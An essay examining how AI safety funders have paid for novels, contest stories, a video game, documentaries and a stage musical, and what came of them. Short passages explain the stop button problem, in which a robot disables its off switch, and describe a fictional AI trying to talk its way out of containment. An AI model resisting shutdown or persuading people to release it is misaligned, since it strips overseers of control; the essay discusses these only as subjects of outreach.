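The writer dr_s won third prize with two stories. One of them, *Mirror, Mirror*, borrows a familiar fairy tale. Its author described it as mostly about orthogonality and the difficulty of alignment, but the judges praised it for exploring errors of interpretability (mistakes about what is happening inside a machine). If the author and expert judges emphasise different lessons, we can hardly expect a newcomer to find a particular one.

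In *The Tale of the Lion and the Boy*, dr_s reworked old tales of children raised by animals as an allegory about trying to turn a superintelligence to one's own advantage. The judges thought it showed the gap between minds of different ability and the illusion that another mind is easy to read. The choice of characters is clever because readers belong to the more intelligent species, so they know what a boy can grow up to do and can see how little a lion's plans for him are worth. *Writing Doom* similarly compares people and ants, but the audience has to imagine being the ants.

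Baylee Brits, a literary scholar at the University of New South Wales, has asked whether a fable can adequately portray the catastrophes that alignment theory describes. Brits notes that Aesop's fables often reveal a hidden intelligence, which suits a story about a deceptive AI. But a traditional fable ends with a foolish animal suffering and the others learning from it, and after an extinction nobody is left to learn. Ngo avoids this problem by ending the story before the king decides.

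### Forum readers and a YouTube audience

Forum scores are only a rough guide to how widely the 2021 stories were read, because votes from established members count for more. EA Forum's *Creative Writing Contest* page shows 378 points and 47 comments for the first-prize winner, *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing*, and 39 points for Andrew Kao's *Do Good Better*, which won $3,000. The post announcing the contest scored 149, more than any story except the winner.

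Gertler expected the Centre for Effective Altruism to share the winners on social media, but by the time he announced them he had left the organisation and passed the planning to his successor. One volunteer recorded the winning story for the forum's podcast, another prepared excerpts for Instagram, and a third offered to guarantee up to $1,500 for good recordings of the stories and of some unrelated discussions about AI. These efforts made the stories easier to enjoy, though the podcast mostly serves people who already visit the forum.

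Commenters on the AI Fables announcement predicted the same problem. A writer who had won prizes in both the 2021 contest and FLI's Worldbuilding Contest warned that even winning stories don't usually circulate widely, and recommended adapting work that was already popular. Another commenter suggested treating the contest as a search for scripts, guessing that a tweet about a video would bring it a few hundred viewers, while one about a short story would bring fewer than ten readers. Sasi already hoped to turn some of the fables into audiobooks, animations and an anthology. After the contest, the organisers still planned an anthology of selected stories from the retreat and elsewhere, but they named no publisher or date.

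The EA Forum post with the 2023 results got 39 points and no comments. A fable on LessWrong about a king and a random process has 311 points, according to LessWrong's *Parables and Fables*. It was posted months before the contest opened, so LessWrong's readers evidently like fables whether or not there is a prize.

Ngo's story got its best chance of reaching outsiders in November 2024, when the YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated version. Writer (2024), in *The King and the Golem*, reported that the film cut only some dialogue tags from Ngo's text. The channel had 470,000 subscribers and averaged about 290,000 views per video in August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*. Excluding one video with 5.5 million views, the average was about 245,000. If the golem film matched that, its audience was around a fifth of that for *Writing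 Doom*. The story won $1,500, but the prize didn't pay for the animation, which must have cost much more.

Even that audience may include many insiders. OutlierKit, which sells tools for analysing YouTube channels, describes the typical viewer as a highly educated young man already involved in AI safety or effective altruism. OutlierKit infers this from video titles and similar channels, so the evidence is weak, but the description fits a channel that often adapts essays the community already likes.

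Ngo's *Book Announcement* (2025) introduced *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 stories published by Encour Press, most of them revised versions of work he had posted online. The blogger Deane Barker, a general reader, read it on a newsletter's recommendation. In a review also called *The Gentle Romance*, he found the stories so hard to follow that he doubted he had understood any of them. They are dense science fiction set in technically detailed worlds, which is much harder for a newcomer to follow than a tale about a king who can't trust his servant.

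## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for novels and a video game

Between 2019 and 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $40,000 to one novelist, $15,000 to another and $100,000 to a small game studio for stories that had not yet been written. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the first of these grants, publicly defended it at much greater length than the contest organisers defended their prizes, so readers can compare what he expected with what the fund got.

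### A prolific amateur

In August 2019 the fund gave Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg $20,000 for three months' work on fiction about existential risk. (A copy of the announcement on an effective altruism forum lists $13,500, but only the larger figure fits the total EA Funds reported for the round.) She had worked as an intensive-care nurse and then in operations for effective altruist organisations.

According to EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019), she wanted to see whether she could write an original novel about existential risk and related themes, such as burnout, long-term planning and cooperation between people with different beliefs. She expected a good novel to take about a year. In three months she hoped to produce a detailed outline and several chapters, and to learn whether writing full-time suited her.

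In two years, mostly while working full-time, she had written 1.2 million words of fan fiction based on Mercedes Lackey's fantasy trilogy *The Last Herald-Mage*. She had read technical work on AI safety and decision theory as research for it. About ten effective altruists read her drafts and told her how well she had handled the ideas.

Habryka asked whether fiction of this kind was valuable, whether this author could write it, and whether the money would significantly affect how much or how well she wrote. The grant would succeed only if all three answers were yes. If each had an independent 50% chance of being yes, the grant would have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding.

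### What famous books can prove

On the first question, Habryka's main historical example was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel that Aaron Gertler also cited when he announced the 2021 writing contest. Habryka said it was very likely the most important means of recruiting productive AI alignment researchers.

He added three more examples to show how large the effects of fiction can be, without claiming that those effects were good. Ayn Rand's novels played a large role in the rise and spread of neoliberalism. Almost every religion, culture and nation rests on shared stories, though he admitted that believers often take these as true rather than as fiction. Many people credit Francis Bacon's unfinished utopia *The New Atlantis* with inspiring the Royal Society, which did a great deal for the scientific revolution.

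Bacon died in 1626, 34 years before the Royal Society began. So even a spectacular success may take longer than people who worry about AI think they have.

As with Gertler's list, the larger problem is that famous successes don't show how often stories succeed. At the rate of Dixon-Luinenburg's grant, a year's work on a novel would cost $80,000. Suppose another *Methods of Rationality* would be worth $20 million to the fund. If one funded novel in a hundred did that well, the average novel would be worth $200,000, two and a half times its cost. If one in a thousand did, the average would be $20,000, a quarter of its cost. The list of famous books could be the same in either case. Habryka had no estimate of the success rate, and no charitable funder had paid for any of the works he named.

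He also ran LessWrong, the forum where many readers of *Methods of Rationality* ended up, so he would have met people the book had recruited far more often than people it had bored or put off. And some of the researchers it recruited would have entered the field without it.

One forum reader asked Habryka why *Crystal Society*, a novel plainly about the alignment problem, had recruited so few people in comparison, and what had held back *Friendship is Optimal*, another piece of fan fiction about AI. Habryka thought it was a good question but said a proper answer would take more writing than he had time for. The question matters because a funder has to know what separated the hit from the other works in order to select for it.

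Another reader suggested that the best recruiting books reach people one or two steps away from the field. *Methods of Rationality* is mostly about scientific thinking and attracts readers who might later take an interest in AI, while *Crystal Society* appeals to people who are already interested. If that is right, most contest organizers have asked for the wrong thing. *Methods of Rationality*, which Habryka considered the field's best recruiting tool, would probably have done badly in the Future of Life Institute's 2024 contest, where the judges' first criterion was how well an entry conveyed the risks of superintelligence.

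### Where fiction beats an essay

Habryka's second argument for fiction was that stories teach habits of thought better than non-fiction does, because a reader can watch a character use them. His example was Aesop's fables, which are easier to remember than a book of moral rules. He added that stories can establish norms by showing what happens to people who break or follow them. They can also give a group a common language by showing concepts in use, and common goals by describing a future worth working towards. They reach more people too, since most of us find a story more exciting than an abstract description.

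Only the last of these advantages has much to do with informing the public. The other four matter most within a community whose members have to think clearly and work together. So Habryka's reasons for funding fiction differ from those of the Future of Life Institute, which wanted entries to reach people new to the subject. A novel with two thousand readers would fail to educate the public, but it could be worth many times $80,000 if three of those readers became good alignment researchers.

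He also named specific things that fiction does badly. It is poor at weighing ideas carefully, especially when that requires data, because novels don't usually contain graphs or tables. It is poor at precise technical definitions and at carrying on a debate with other writers and researchers. It also suits some subjects badly, because people judge them better from a distance than through a vivid example. He suggested that the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five) might be one.

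These weaknesses matter a great deal for AI risk. Whether a very capable system would pursue its own goals, and how soon anyone could build one, are questions about evidence and definitions. People may also answer them better with some detachment, since a vivid catastrophe can seem likely merely because it is easy to picture. The Future of Life Institute made a similar point about frightening stories in 2022. Habryka noted that a story can include passages of explanation, as *Writing Doom* later did by giving its best lines to a PhD student, but a character who explains something well is persuasive even if the explanation is false.

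Habryka thought that writing about existential risk and effective altruism leaned too far towards non-fiction, so spending some money on novels was a worthwhile experiment. He didn't claim that fiction was better overall. His narrower claim is much easier to defend because the average novel doesn't have to do well, as long as funders learn something from the first few. They can only learn from the experiment if somebody records how it turned out.

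### The only applicant

Habryka judged the author partly by her writing. A few people whose taste he trusted had read her fan fiction, and many said they had gained something from it, such as better skills in a crisis or a clearer idea of moral philosophy. He had read her blog and her LessWrong posts. He had also watched her organise events and run workshop logistics, which made him more confident that she could finish a large project and promote it to outsiders.

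A contest judge would have known little of this but would have had a finished manuscript, which is more direct evidence of whether someone can write a novel. Nearly everyone whose opinion Habryka cited belonged to the same community as the author, as did all ten of her test readers. They could tell her whether she had described an idea correctly, but not whether an outsider would understand it.

Habryka had two main worries. The grantee might lose motivation, because writing fiction to serve a purpose is different from writing it for pleasure, or the novel might be gripping and well written but fail to help anyone understand the issues. He liked the grant's short term because it let her change course if the work went badly. This addresses the first worry well, since three months is long enough to find out whether she enjoyed the work, but not the second, which nobody can check until outside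 readers have read the book.

He also disclosed that he had recommended her partly because no one else had applied with a project of this kind. He explained that the fund could mostly choose only among its applicants, and that it often backed a project because it was one of the few available of an important type and passed a moderate bar for quality. He had considered publishing a list of projects he would like to see, but hesitated because he didn't want people to tailor their plans too closely to his enthusiasms.

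That hesitation is nearly the opposite of the Future of Life Institute's approach in 2025, when it asked entrants to spread the ideas in its director's essay. Dixon-Luinenburg chose her own themes, and superintelligence wasn't among those she listed. This freedom also meant that Habryka had nobody to compare her with. A funder can't tell from one application whether the applicant is a pioneer in a neglected field or has missed the reasons others stay away.

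### Paying someone who already writes for nothing

Habryka gave two answers to the third question, which he found the hardest because the application showed that Dixon-Luinenburg wrote a huge amount without a grant.

First, he thought funders should not refuse to pay people merely because they would do valuable work for free. Rewards help people stay motivated over the long term, and a grant to one novelist shows others that money is available. This is reasonable, but the benefit would then come from books that other people might write later rather than from hers.

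His second answer was that he expected full-time work to be qualitatively different from work done in spare hours, especially in the parts she found less stimulating, such as editing, restructuring and polishing. Her own figures support this. She had averaged 60,000 words a month, enough to draft an ordinary novel in about two months, but she allowed a year for a good one. Most of the extra time would presumably have gone into planning and revision, which hobbyists tend to skip.

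A reader asked what success would look like and pointed out that *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about training child soldiers, often appears on military reading lists. Habryka agreed that a place on a list like that would be a good sign of reach, though hard to achieve. He said he would try to define success more fully later.

### What the fund got for its money

In November 2019 the fund gave Dixon-Luinenburg another $20,000. Habryka (2019) wrote that her drafts were promising enough to deserve it, but that she should look for other funders afterwards, because he hoped the book would be far enough along by then for outsiders to judge it. The project's one-line description had changed slightly, from fiction on existential risk to fiction conveying ideas from effective altruism and rationality.

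Two grants of $20,000 would have covered six months at the original rate, half the time she thought a good novel needed. The fund therefore paid for the project's cheapest and most uncertain stage and left the rest to publishers or donors who had never shown an interest in this sort of book.

The grants do not seem to have led to an original novel. Dixon-Luinenburg's LessWrong profile links to her page on a fan-fiction site and mentions a year she spent writing for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, in 2022. She has also written on LessWrong about looking for more unlikeable villains for a current fiction project. She may have written the book without publishing it, or used parts of it elsewhere. The grants may also have helped her as a writer, and journalism for Vox reaches far more people than most first novels do. But Habryka had described a different benefit, and nobody has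 shown that the grants led to her work for Vox.

In 2022 the fund made another grant for fiction, giving Timothy Underwood $15,000 towards a novel. The fund's grant reports give the reasons for its grants but seldom the results, and the fund has published no assessment of what either novelist achieved.

Funders can also avoid the uncertainty of a new book by giving away an existing one. Earlier in 2019, Habryka had recommended a grant to hand out copies of *Methods of Rationality* at two mathematics competitions for school students, the International Mathematical Olympiad and its European counterpart for girls. The organisers would give the books as prizes to about 650 contestants. He reasoned that the contestants were very able, young enough to change their plans, and likely to benefit from an engaging book about scientific thinking. He was least sure that the team, which he didn't know,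 could carry out the plan.

This had an important advantage over funding a new novel because the book already existed and had won people over. The fund needed only to get it to promising readers, and it knew who they were. But the approach can't produce the next such book. The contestants also hadn't chosen to read this one, so the reactions of people who found it themselves and stayed up all night reading it are a poor guide to how 650 teenagers will respond to a free copy.

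### A robot with an off switch

In July 2022 the fund made its largest known grant of this kind, giving $100,000 to Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game that would explain the stop button problem to the public and to people working in science and engineering. The company had previously released one game, the city-builder *NewCity*.

The problem starts from a point *Writing Doom* makes with chess, that a machine with a goal has a reason to stay switched on. It is a problem rather than just a warning because the obvious repairs fail. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 10 points for a clean house and nothing if its owner presses the stop button, and it estimates a 30% chance that the owner will press it. A robot that maximises points will disable the button, because it then expects 10 points instead of 7.

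The designers could make shutdown attractive by awarding 20 points for it. The robot would then press the button itself or, if it couldn't reach the button, misbehave until the owner pressed it.

A cleverer fix is to give the robot exactly as many points for shutting down as it would have earned by carrying on. It then expects 10 points whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to stop the owner from pressing it or to provoke a press. Researchers call this utility indifference. But the robot also has no reason to keep the button working. It won't take extra care to avoid crushing the wiring, and if it builds a second robot to help with the cleaning, it has no reason to give that one a button.

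This seems a promising subject for a game, because players could try each repair and watch the robot get round it. They would learn why the problem is hard by failing to solve it, whereas a viewer has to take an expert's word for it. But designers usually look for something enjoyable first, throwing out dozens of ideas, and only then work out what players might learn from it. When a funder pays for a particular lesson, the designer has to start with the lesson and look for a way to make it enjoyable. One participant in a later discussion of the grant quoted an argument that no designer can count on finding the fun in an arbitrary topic.

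### The complaint and the reply

In 2024 a critic went through the fund's public records and searched for the game online. Almost two years after the grant, the critic found no mention of the game except the grant record. The studio had meanwhile stopped developing *NewCity* and released its code. The critic said that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had already explained the stop button problem clearly in 2017. The critic also said that $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives or paid for about 4,000 cataract operations.

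Habryka, who had also been the main evaluator of this grant, replied that he probably wouldn't make it again. He said the creator didn't seem to have done very much with the money, though something might still come out. Habryka had approved the grant when funding was most abundant, partly because of donations connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and when good projects were extremely hard to find. He still considered games a promising way to explain ideas about safety. He wrote that most early-stage software projects come to nothing, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of an engineer's time at market salaries.

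That last figure weakens his case as much as it helps. If $100,000 buys so little, the fund was unlikely to get a finished, marketed game for it, and could have known this in 2022. Abundant money explains why the fund approved a weak project, but it doesn't make the project stronger.

The fund had promised its donors to spend their money on the long-term future, so its managers could not have spent it on saving children's lives or on cataract operations. The comparison with such causes therefore matters mainly to donors deciding which fund to support. Several participants treated it as a question for donors, and the managers answered that nobody should expect from them the rigour that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, applies to global health. The fund's average grant was about $40,000, whereas GiveWell's was over $5 million.

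Another participant's objection is harder to answer. The participant accepted that nobody can predict whether a game or a video will catch on, but argued that whether it gets made "shouldn't be a big roll of the dice". A funder who backs risky ideas expects most of them to fail with the public, but if a project never reaches the public, the funder doesn't learn whether the idea was any good. Habryka could say after this grant that games were still a promising medium because the grant had not tested them.

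Staged payments would have limited the loss. If the fund had paid $20,000 for a playable prototype and held back $80,000 until it had seen one, the expected cost would have been $44,000, assuming a 70% chance that the project would stall at that point. One of the managers confirmed that the grant had no such schedule, though the fund had used them before. The manager said the fund would probably tie payments to concrete results if it made a similar grant again, but warned that agreeing on those results can double the time it takes to assess an application.

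The fund could have reclaimed the money in some circumstances, but the manager was reluctant to do so for poor progress alone unless both sides had defined good progress in advance. The manager believed the studio had put in the hours it promised.

The fund could have paid the game studio in stages, as it did with Dixon-Luinenburg. Habryka gave her enough for three months, read what she wrote, paid for a second period and then told her to look for funding elsewhere. The fund still got no published novel, but it risked $20,000 at a time. The game studio received more than twice as much as she did, without having to show anything first.

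The game does not appear to have come out since. Another manager said in 2024 that progress reports on "speculative advocacy" grants had rarely shown good results, though the fund had made few such grants, and that AI safety now had better uses for money. The fund nevertheless helped pay for *Seat at the Table*, by a filmmaker who had already drawn a large audience.

### Did Universal Paperclips change anything?

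The most useful part of the argument over Lone Pine Games was about *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 game by Frank Lantz, who teaches game design at New York University. The player is an AI that makes paperclips, at first one per click. The player then buys machines, invents better ones, and eventually wins by turning all the matter in the universe into paperclips. Lantz took the idea from Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and let players experience it from the AI's side, and most of them find that they want more paperclips too.

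More than 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days. A sceptic in the discussion granted that it was popular, faithful to the idea and good, but saw almost no lasting effect. The sceptic knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it, no important writing that built on it, and no change in policy. The sceptic argued that if a hit by a professor of game design had so little effect, the typical grantee, who would probably make a worse game or none, should expect even less.

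Others disagreed. One person knew several people who said they had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game, and guessed that it had very likely been worth more than $100,000. Another had played it 6 to 12 months before reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which persuaded them to make AI risk a priority, and thought the game had made the book easier to absorb. A third compared the game to advertising, which companies keep paying for even though hardly anyone can name a purchase they made because of a single advert. This person argued that with hundreds of thousands of players, even a tiny effect on each could add up.

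The comparison with advertising shows why a lack of anecdotes doesn't prove that the game had no effect. But companies can measure advertising by running it in some places and not in others, and nobody has done anything similar for *Universal Paperclips*. The sceptic also had a good answer, that people do credit Robert Miles's videos with their decision to work on AI safety. One of his introductory videos had about 150,000 views after two years, a third of what the game drew in 11 days. If people could never trace this kind of influence, they wouldn't credit his videos either. The difference is probably that Miles tells viewers the danger is real and people are working on it, while somebody can finish *Universal Paperclips* thinking it was a clever joke.

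Even the favourable estimate gives little support to the Lone Pine grant. If *Universal Paperclips* was worth $100,000 and a new studio had a one-in-ten chance of matching it, the grant was worth $10,000, a tenth of its cost. For the grant to break even at those odds, *Universal Paperclips* would need to have been worth $1 million. Perhaps it was, since a single good researcher might be worth that much to the fund. One defender suggested asking people in the field how they came to it, and guessed that such a survey by a large funder would find one or two who mentioned the game.

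The fund itself gathered little evidence of this kind. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, used mostly public information to check how some of its early grants had turned out and to see how much an outsider could learn that way. He kept a fuller version private, partly because publishing it might upset or harm researchers who had produced nothing. This was considerate, but it leaves the next funder of a novel or game with few failures to learn from. Three years later, one of the fund's managers said it had commissioned its own evaluations and been unhappy with them.

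### A successor with other priorities

The fund closed in 2026, having made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017 (Lundin, 2026, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). The grants to Dixon-Luinenburg, Underwood and Lone Pine Games came to $155,000, less than 0.5% of that total. Their failure would have been a small loss to the fund if it had learned from them.

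The fund's managers left because other funders had moved into AI safety, they thought they could do more good elsewhere, and the parent charity's legal limits made grants to individuals and companies awkward. Those limits would often have complicated grants for fiction, which go to novelists and game studios. One of the managers wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they retired the name because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This was true of the fiction grants, since Habryka wrote the case for them, knew the first novelist and evaluated the game.

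The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to give roughly a quarter to the new Transformative AI Fund and distribute the rest themselves, largely through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. The platform's evaluators rank projects, and donors choose whose rankings to follow. Nearly all the old fund's pending applications went into the platform's first round, with the applicants' permission. Habryka planned to take part in the round, so he may still help decide whether novels get funded.

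EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* opened in August 2026 with a full-time staff. Its page lists technical research, policy analysis, forecasting, advocacy and demonstration projects among the work it supports, but doesn't mention fiction, films or games. A writer could still apply, perhaps under advocacy. Individuals are eligible, and the usual grant of $10,000 to $150,000 would cover a novel or a small game. Lundin, who runs the fund, expects some of its best grants to go to projects that nobody there would have thought to request.

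But Lundin thinks the field mainly lacks organisations that can hire people and use large donations. A novelist working alone doesn't relieve that shortage, whereas in 2019 Habryka could argue that hardly anyone else was writing such books. The new fund has promised quarterly reports with sample explanations of its grants, the first before the end of 2026.

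## Grants for films, documentaries and a stage musical

The Long-Term Future Fund's largest known grant for a story was $100,000, but a documentary good enough for a streaming service can cost many times as much. Filmmakers who want to warn the public about AI have therefore combined small donations with foundation grants and private investment. Other funders pay creators who already have an audience and hope these creators will keep returning to the subject.

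### Making God

In spring 2025, Mike Narouei and Connor Axiotes asked donors for £226,500 ($293,046) to film *Making God*, a feature documentary about the race to build AGI. Narouei, the director, had been creative director at ControlAI, and Axiotes, the producer, had advised a British cabinet minister on communications. They wanted to reach people who may know nothing about AI beyond ChatGPT, and they named *Blackfish* and *The Social Dilemma* among the films they took as models.

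According to Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*, the makers planned to get the film into a major festival such as Sundance and then sell it to a streaming service. They expected 8 million viewers in a conservative scenario and more than 25 million in an optimistic one. The plan was for these viewers to become an "informed constituency" that could support responsible AI policies at critical moments over the next two to five years. At best, some would protest, contact their legislators or join a movement.

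The conservative figure is still somewhat optimistic because it assumes that a streaming service buys the film. The makers say major festivals accept 1% to 3% of submissions. Suppose the film had a 2% chance at each of the three festivals they named, and a service would buy it only if one of them accepted it. It would then have about a 6% chance of reaching 8 million people, or an expected audience of about 470,000. *Writing Doom* has had 1.2 million views. A film with a professional crew and interviews with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio should do much better than the average festival entry, but it would need a 15% chance of a sale for its expected audience to match those views. People who choose a documentary on Netflix may also watch more of it than people who click on a YouTube video.

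Narouei and Axiotes promised to survey viewers' understanding of AI risk before and after the film. Funders would learn much more from this than from a view count. They also planned to follow opinion polls on regulation, but polls can't separate one film's effect from that of everything else people hear about AI.

The first budget left out editing, music and archive footage. Donors had given $198,624 by August 2025, about two thirds of the goal, according to Axiotes's *'Making God'*. Earlier that summer he had estimated that the film still needed about $150,000 for the remaining interviews and $351,000 for post-production. One interview, with the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, had cost just over $17,000. The crew had less than a week's notice and had to rent a location in New York. Axiotes said he would pay the same again, because streaming services expect footage of that quality.

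By March 2026 the makers had raised or secured about $1.6 million, more than five times their original request. The money came from philanthropic investors, private funders and a co-production deal with Insight Films, a British company whose documentaries have appeared on Netflix. In July Axiotes announced that the film was fully financed, and the page was closed to donations. The makers aimed to finish editing by the end of 2026. Because they have released only a teaser and trailers, nobody can yet check their theory.

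Axiotes credits Manifund's donors with getting the film started. If he is right, their $200,000 helped attract seven times as much from others. A grant to an early-stage film can therefore do more than its size suggests, if the later funders would otherwise have spent their money on something unrelated.

### Doubts about the film

Michaël Trazzi, who also makes documentaries about AI, supported the project but questioned its plan on Manifund. In mid-2025 he put the total budget at $730,000 or more, which would place the film in the most expensive tenth of British documentaries. He thought a hit would need exclusive material, such as interviews with whistleblowers from AI companies, whereas Hinton had already made similar arguments in many long interviews. He also asked whether private investors would share the proceeds of a sale while donors got nothing. Donors to a film about AI risk presumably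 want influence rather than profit, but if investors would have paid for the film anyway, the donations only increased the investors' returns.

Trazzi warned that another documentary, involving the technology critic Tristan Harris, might overshadow *Making God*. In March 2026, while *Making God* was still filming, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas with a Hollywood distributor. Its producers had consulted Harris, according to Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*.

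A member of the Long-Term Future Fund's team was more concerned about honesty. Commenting in a personal capacity on *Creating 'Making God'*, the makers' appeal on an effective altruism forum, he said the project was probably promising but thought a misleading documentary would do slight harm. He said it was easy to mislead people and that much of the AI safety community's public communication had already done so. He particularly disliked campaigns that blur the difference between deepfakes (faked recordings of real people) and global catastrophes.

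Axiotes replied that the film would cover small and large risks but keep them distinct. He believes most people feel more threatened by unemployment than by the end of the world. The film would therefore explain the risk to their jobs, then show that an AI able to do those jobs could also help terrorists make biological weapons. The connection is fair, since both dangers come from the same general ability. But both involve people using AI for their own ends, so a viewer could accept both and still doubt that an AI might escape human control, a possibility Suzy Shepherd spent most of *Writing Doom* arguing for.

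Donors had little control over the message. Austin Chen approved the project for Manifund although he thought AI companies and their chief executives were mostly doing good work. He said that the site aims to be neutral and that the film fitted its mission of educating people about AI risks. In 2025 the makers promised to make an "objective and truth-seeking" film to find out whether people should be worried or optimistic. By March 2026 they were describing a film about "people power" and whether anyone is going to stop the race to AGI. What they learned while filming may have changed their minds, but anyone who had donated to the film as first described couldn't take the money back. Insight Films, which supplied three senior producers, is much better placed to influence the final cut than any early donor.

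Narouei and Axiotes have since founded a company, Tail End Films, and are raising money to keep it going into 2027. They hope to develop a fictional feature and a three-part documentary series, because a streaming service that buys one film sometimes commits to another. Early donors may have helped to start a studio, which could matter more than the first film if the sale of that film goes through.

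### A finished documentary with few viewers

Trazzi's own documentary, about a California AI safety bill (SB-1047) that the governor vetoed in 2024, went over budget. He had planned to spend six weeks and $55,000 on it, but it took 27 weeks and $157,000, as he reported in *SB-1047 Documentary*. He raised about $143,000, including $20,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which left him about $14,000 short.

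Part of the delay came from trying to save money. For months Trazzi could afford only one main editor, who had no assistant and lost time to the Los Angeles wildfires. Once he had the money to hire seven people full-time, they did most of the editing in a month. He had also rushed out an early version for a conference, and much of that work became useless when the team changed software. A funder who pays in small instalments to limit risk can therefore make a film slower and more expensive. Staged payments suit a novel or a game prototype better than a film, which needs many people at once.

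*The New York Times* and *Wired* showed interest, but the film didn't fit their rules for publication. Trazzi put it on YouTube in May 2025, about seven months after the veto. By the time he wrote his review, it had 20,000 views and 2,500 hours of watch time there, an average of seven and a half minutes per view, and another 100,000 views on X.

Trazzi's more convincing explanation is that he should have spent longer at the start on what AI safety is and why anyone would regulate AI, since newcomers had no reason to care about the bill. The subject was also old news by the time the documentary came out, whereas Shepherd's *Writing Doom* doesn't depend on any particular event. Trazzi also suspects that people don't expect to watch a documentary on YouTube and would have watched it on a streaming service. The success of *Writing Doom* on YouTube counts against this, though that film is a short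 comedy.

Next time, he would find a distributor before filming. The maker of a film this expensive needs somebody with an audience to commit to showing it, so a distribution plan like those FLI requested from contest entrants in 2025 isn't enough.

### Out of This Box

*Out of This Box: The Last Musical (Written by Humans)* had far less money. It is a comedy about Celephaïs, a start-up that creates the first superintelligent AI. The AI, Jean-Luc, wants people to accept it as conscious and let it out of its security box. One of its creators, a competitive gamer called Markus, wants to be famous for making it. The writers in *Writing Doom* only discuss whether a captive AI could talk its way out, but here the AI is on stage and can try to charm the audience. Some people may notice this, while others may leave thinking that Jean-Luc deserved to be free.

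The writers, the AI researcher Stephan Wäldchen and the composer Lara Weber, first wanted to alert the public to runaway progress in AI. As the news began to cover that danger more often, they made it their main aim to argue for responsible innovation and government regulation, according to *The Last Musical (Written by Humans)*. They also wanted engineers and potential whistleblowers at AI companies to feel that somebody understood their dilemma, and to support them in doing the right thing even if it required sacrifice. Hardly any theatregoers are in that position, but the musical might achieve more by persuading one of them than by entertaining a thousand other people.

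In 2024 the team rehearsed a shortened version in a month and performed it in Berlin, using their own time and €3,013 in donations. The following March they asked for money to stage the full version, which runs for two hours and twenty minutes. Manifund's *Out of This Box* lists three budgets:

| Budget | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| €17,250 | Berlin theatres, five performers without understudies, three musicians, reused sets and a simple recording |
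| €29,800 | Understudies, a larger band, purpose-made sets and a cast album from a home studio |
| €62,400 | A professional set designer, better pay for the creative team, a studio album and performances in the San Francisco Bay Area |

Donors could see what each extra sum would buy, which the first budget for *Making God* didn't show. They could also see that the smallest budget allowed each of the five performers only €500 for the whole production.

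By June 2025 the team had raised $16,905, slightly less than the smallest budget, and decided to go ahead. They estimated that paying everyone even the minimum wage for that year's work would take much more. Even with donations, the makers covered much of the cost themselves, as contest entrants do.

The largest documented contribution was $6,400 from Ryan Kidd, one of Manifund's regrantors. Kidd thought extinction had little mass appeal but that dark comedies can be very popular. He had found the musical hilarious and recognised real personalities from the AI race in its characters. He also expected his money to make a difference, because he doubted that the field's large funders would soon start paying for plays. He calculated that the same money would employ an AI safety researcher for about three weeks, but he chose the musical partly because researchers had plenty of funding at the time.

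Kidd's main worry was that only effective altruists would enjoy the musical. His worry is plausible, since few people outside the field would recognise the caricatures that made him laugh. He encouraged the producers to show the musical to outsiders, survey them and perhaps revise it. This was not a condition of the grant, so the writers kept control of the script.

So far the audiences seem to have been mostly insiders. About 300 people at an effective altruism conference saw the 2024 preview, along with 70 who had no connection to the movement. In an informal poll, many said it had encouraged them to think about and discuss AI safety, but the team gave no numbers. For the full version, the team booked two Berlin theatres in September 2025. One donor saw a performance at that year's effective altruism conference in Berlin, and others watched a screening at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley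 that hosts many AI safety events. One of these donors thought insiders would probably enjoy it but was less sure about everyone else.

A touring production would be hard for a team of amateurs with other jobs. A commenter suggested licensing the show to local groups instead, and Wäldchen replied that the team planned to do so and had written it to be easy to learn. A student production reaches only a few hundred people, but many of them come to see their friends perform and wouldn't otherwise have chosen a show about AI.

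Igor Labutin sought $119,702 for another musical, an immersive show about the promise and risks of AI. With 25 days left, nobody had pledged anything, according to his *AI:Save Our Souls*. Wäldchen and Weber had asked for far less, and many of their donors had already seen the preview or a recording of it.

### Research grants for documentaries

Who Let The Docs Out, a filmmaker-led nonprofit, offers smaller grants at an earlier stage. In spring 2026 it launched the Automation & Humanity Documentary Fund, which gives $8,000 for research on a feature documentary and $4,000 for a short. Filmmakers can spend the money on travelling to find people and stories, searching archives, or shooting test footage.

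The nonprofit argued in its call for applications, *AI SAFETY*, that the AI safety community had recruited top engineers and policy experts but failed to recruit top storytellers. It added that fiction films about AI are everywhere, while emotionally powerful documentaries about the real technology are rare.

Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that funders should prefer documentaries, which may be rare because audiences like them less. A small donor to *Making God* argued that a fictional film or television series would do more to raise awareness, since stories move people more than facts do. The fund tries to combine the two by looking for true stories with strong characters. This approach works better for harms that have already happened to someone than for superintelligence, which nobody has lived through yet, so a documentary about superintelligence has to follow the people who are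 trying to build it, fear it or protest against it.

Documentaries about AI risk are also becoming less rare. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended £100,000 over two years for the production company Nice Light to make one. Open Philanthropy listed the grant under building the community working on global catastrophic risks, so it apparently hoped the film would draw people into that work as well as inform the public. *Machine God*, another documentary seeking money on Manifund, is meant to explain existential risk especially to elites and people in power. The International Documentary Association reported that Catapult, which funds documentaries on many subjects, has backed *The Last Humans*, about Bay Area activists who resist the development of superintelligence. If general documentary funders will pay for such films, money from AI safety donors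 makes less difference to them than Kidd's money did to the musical.

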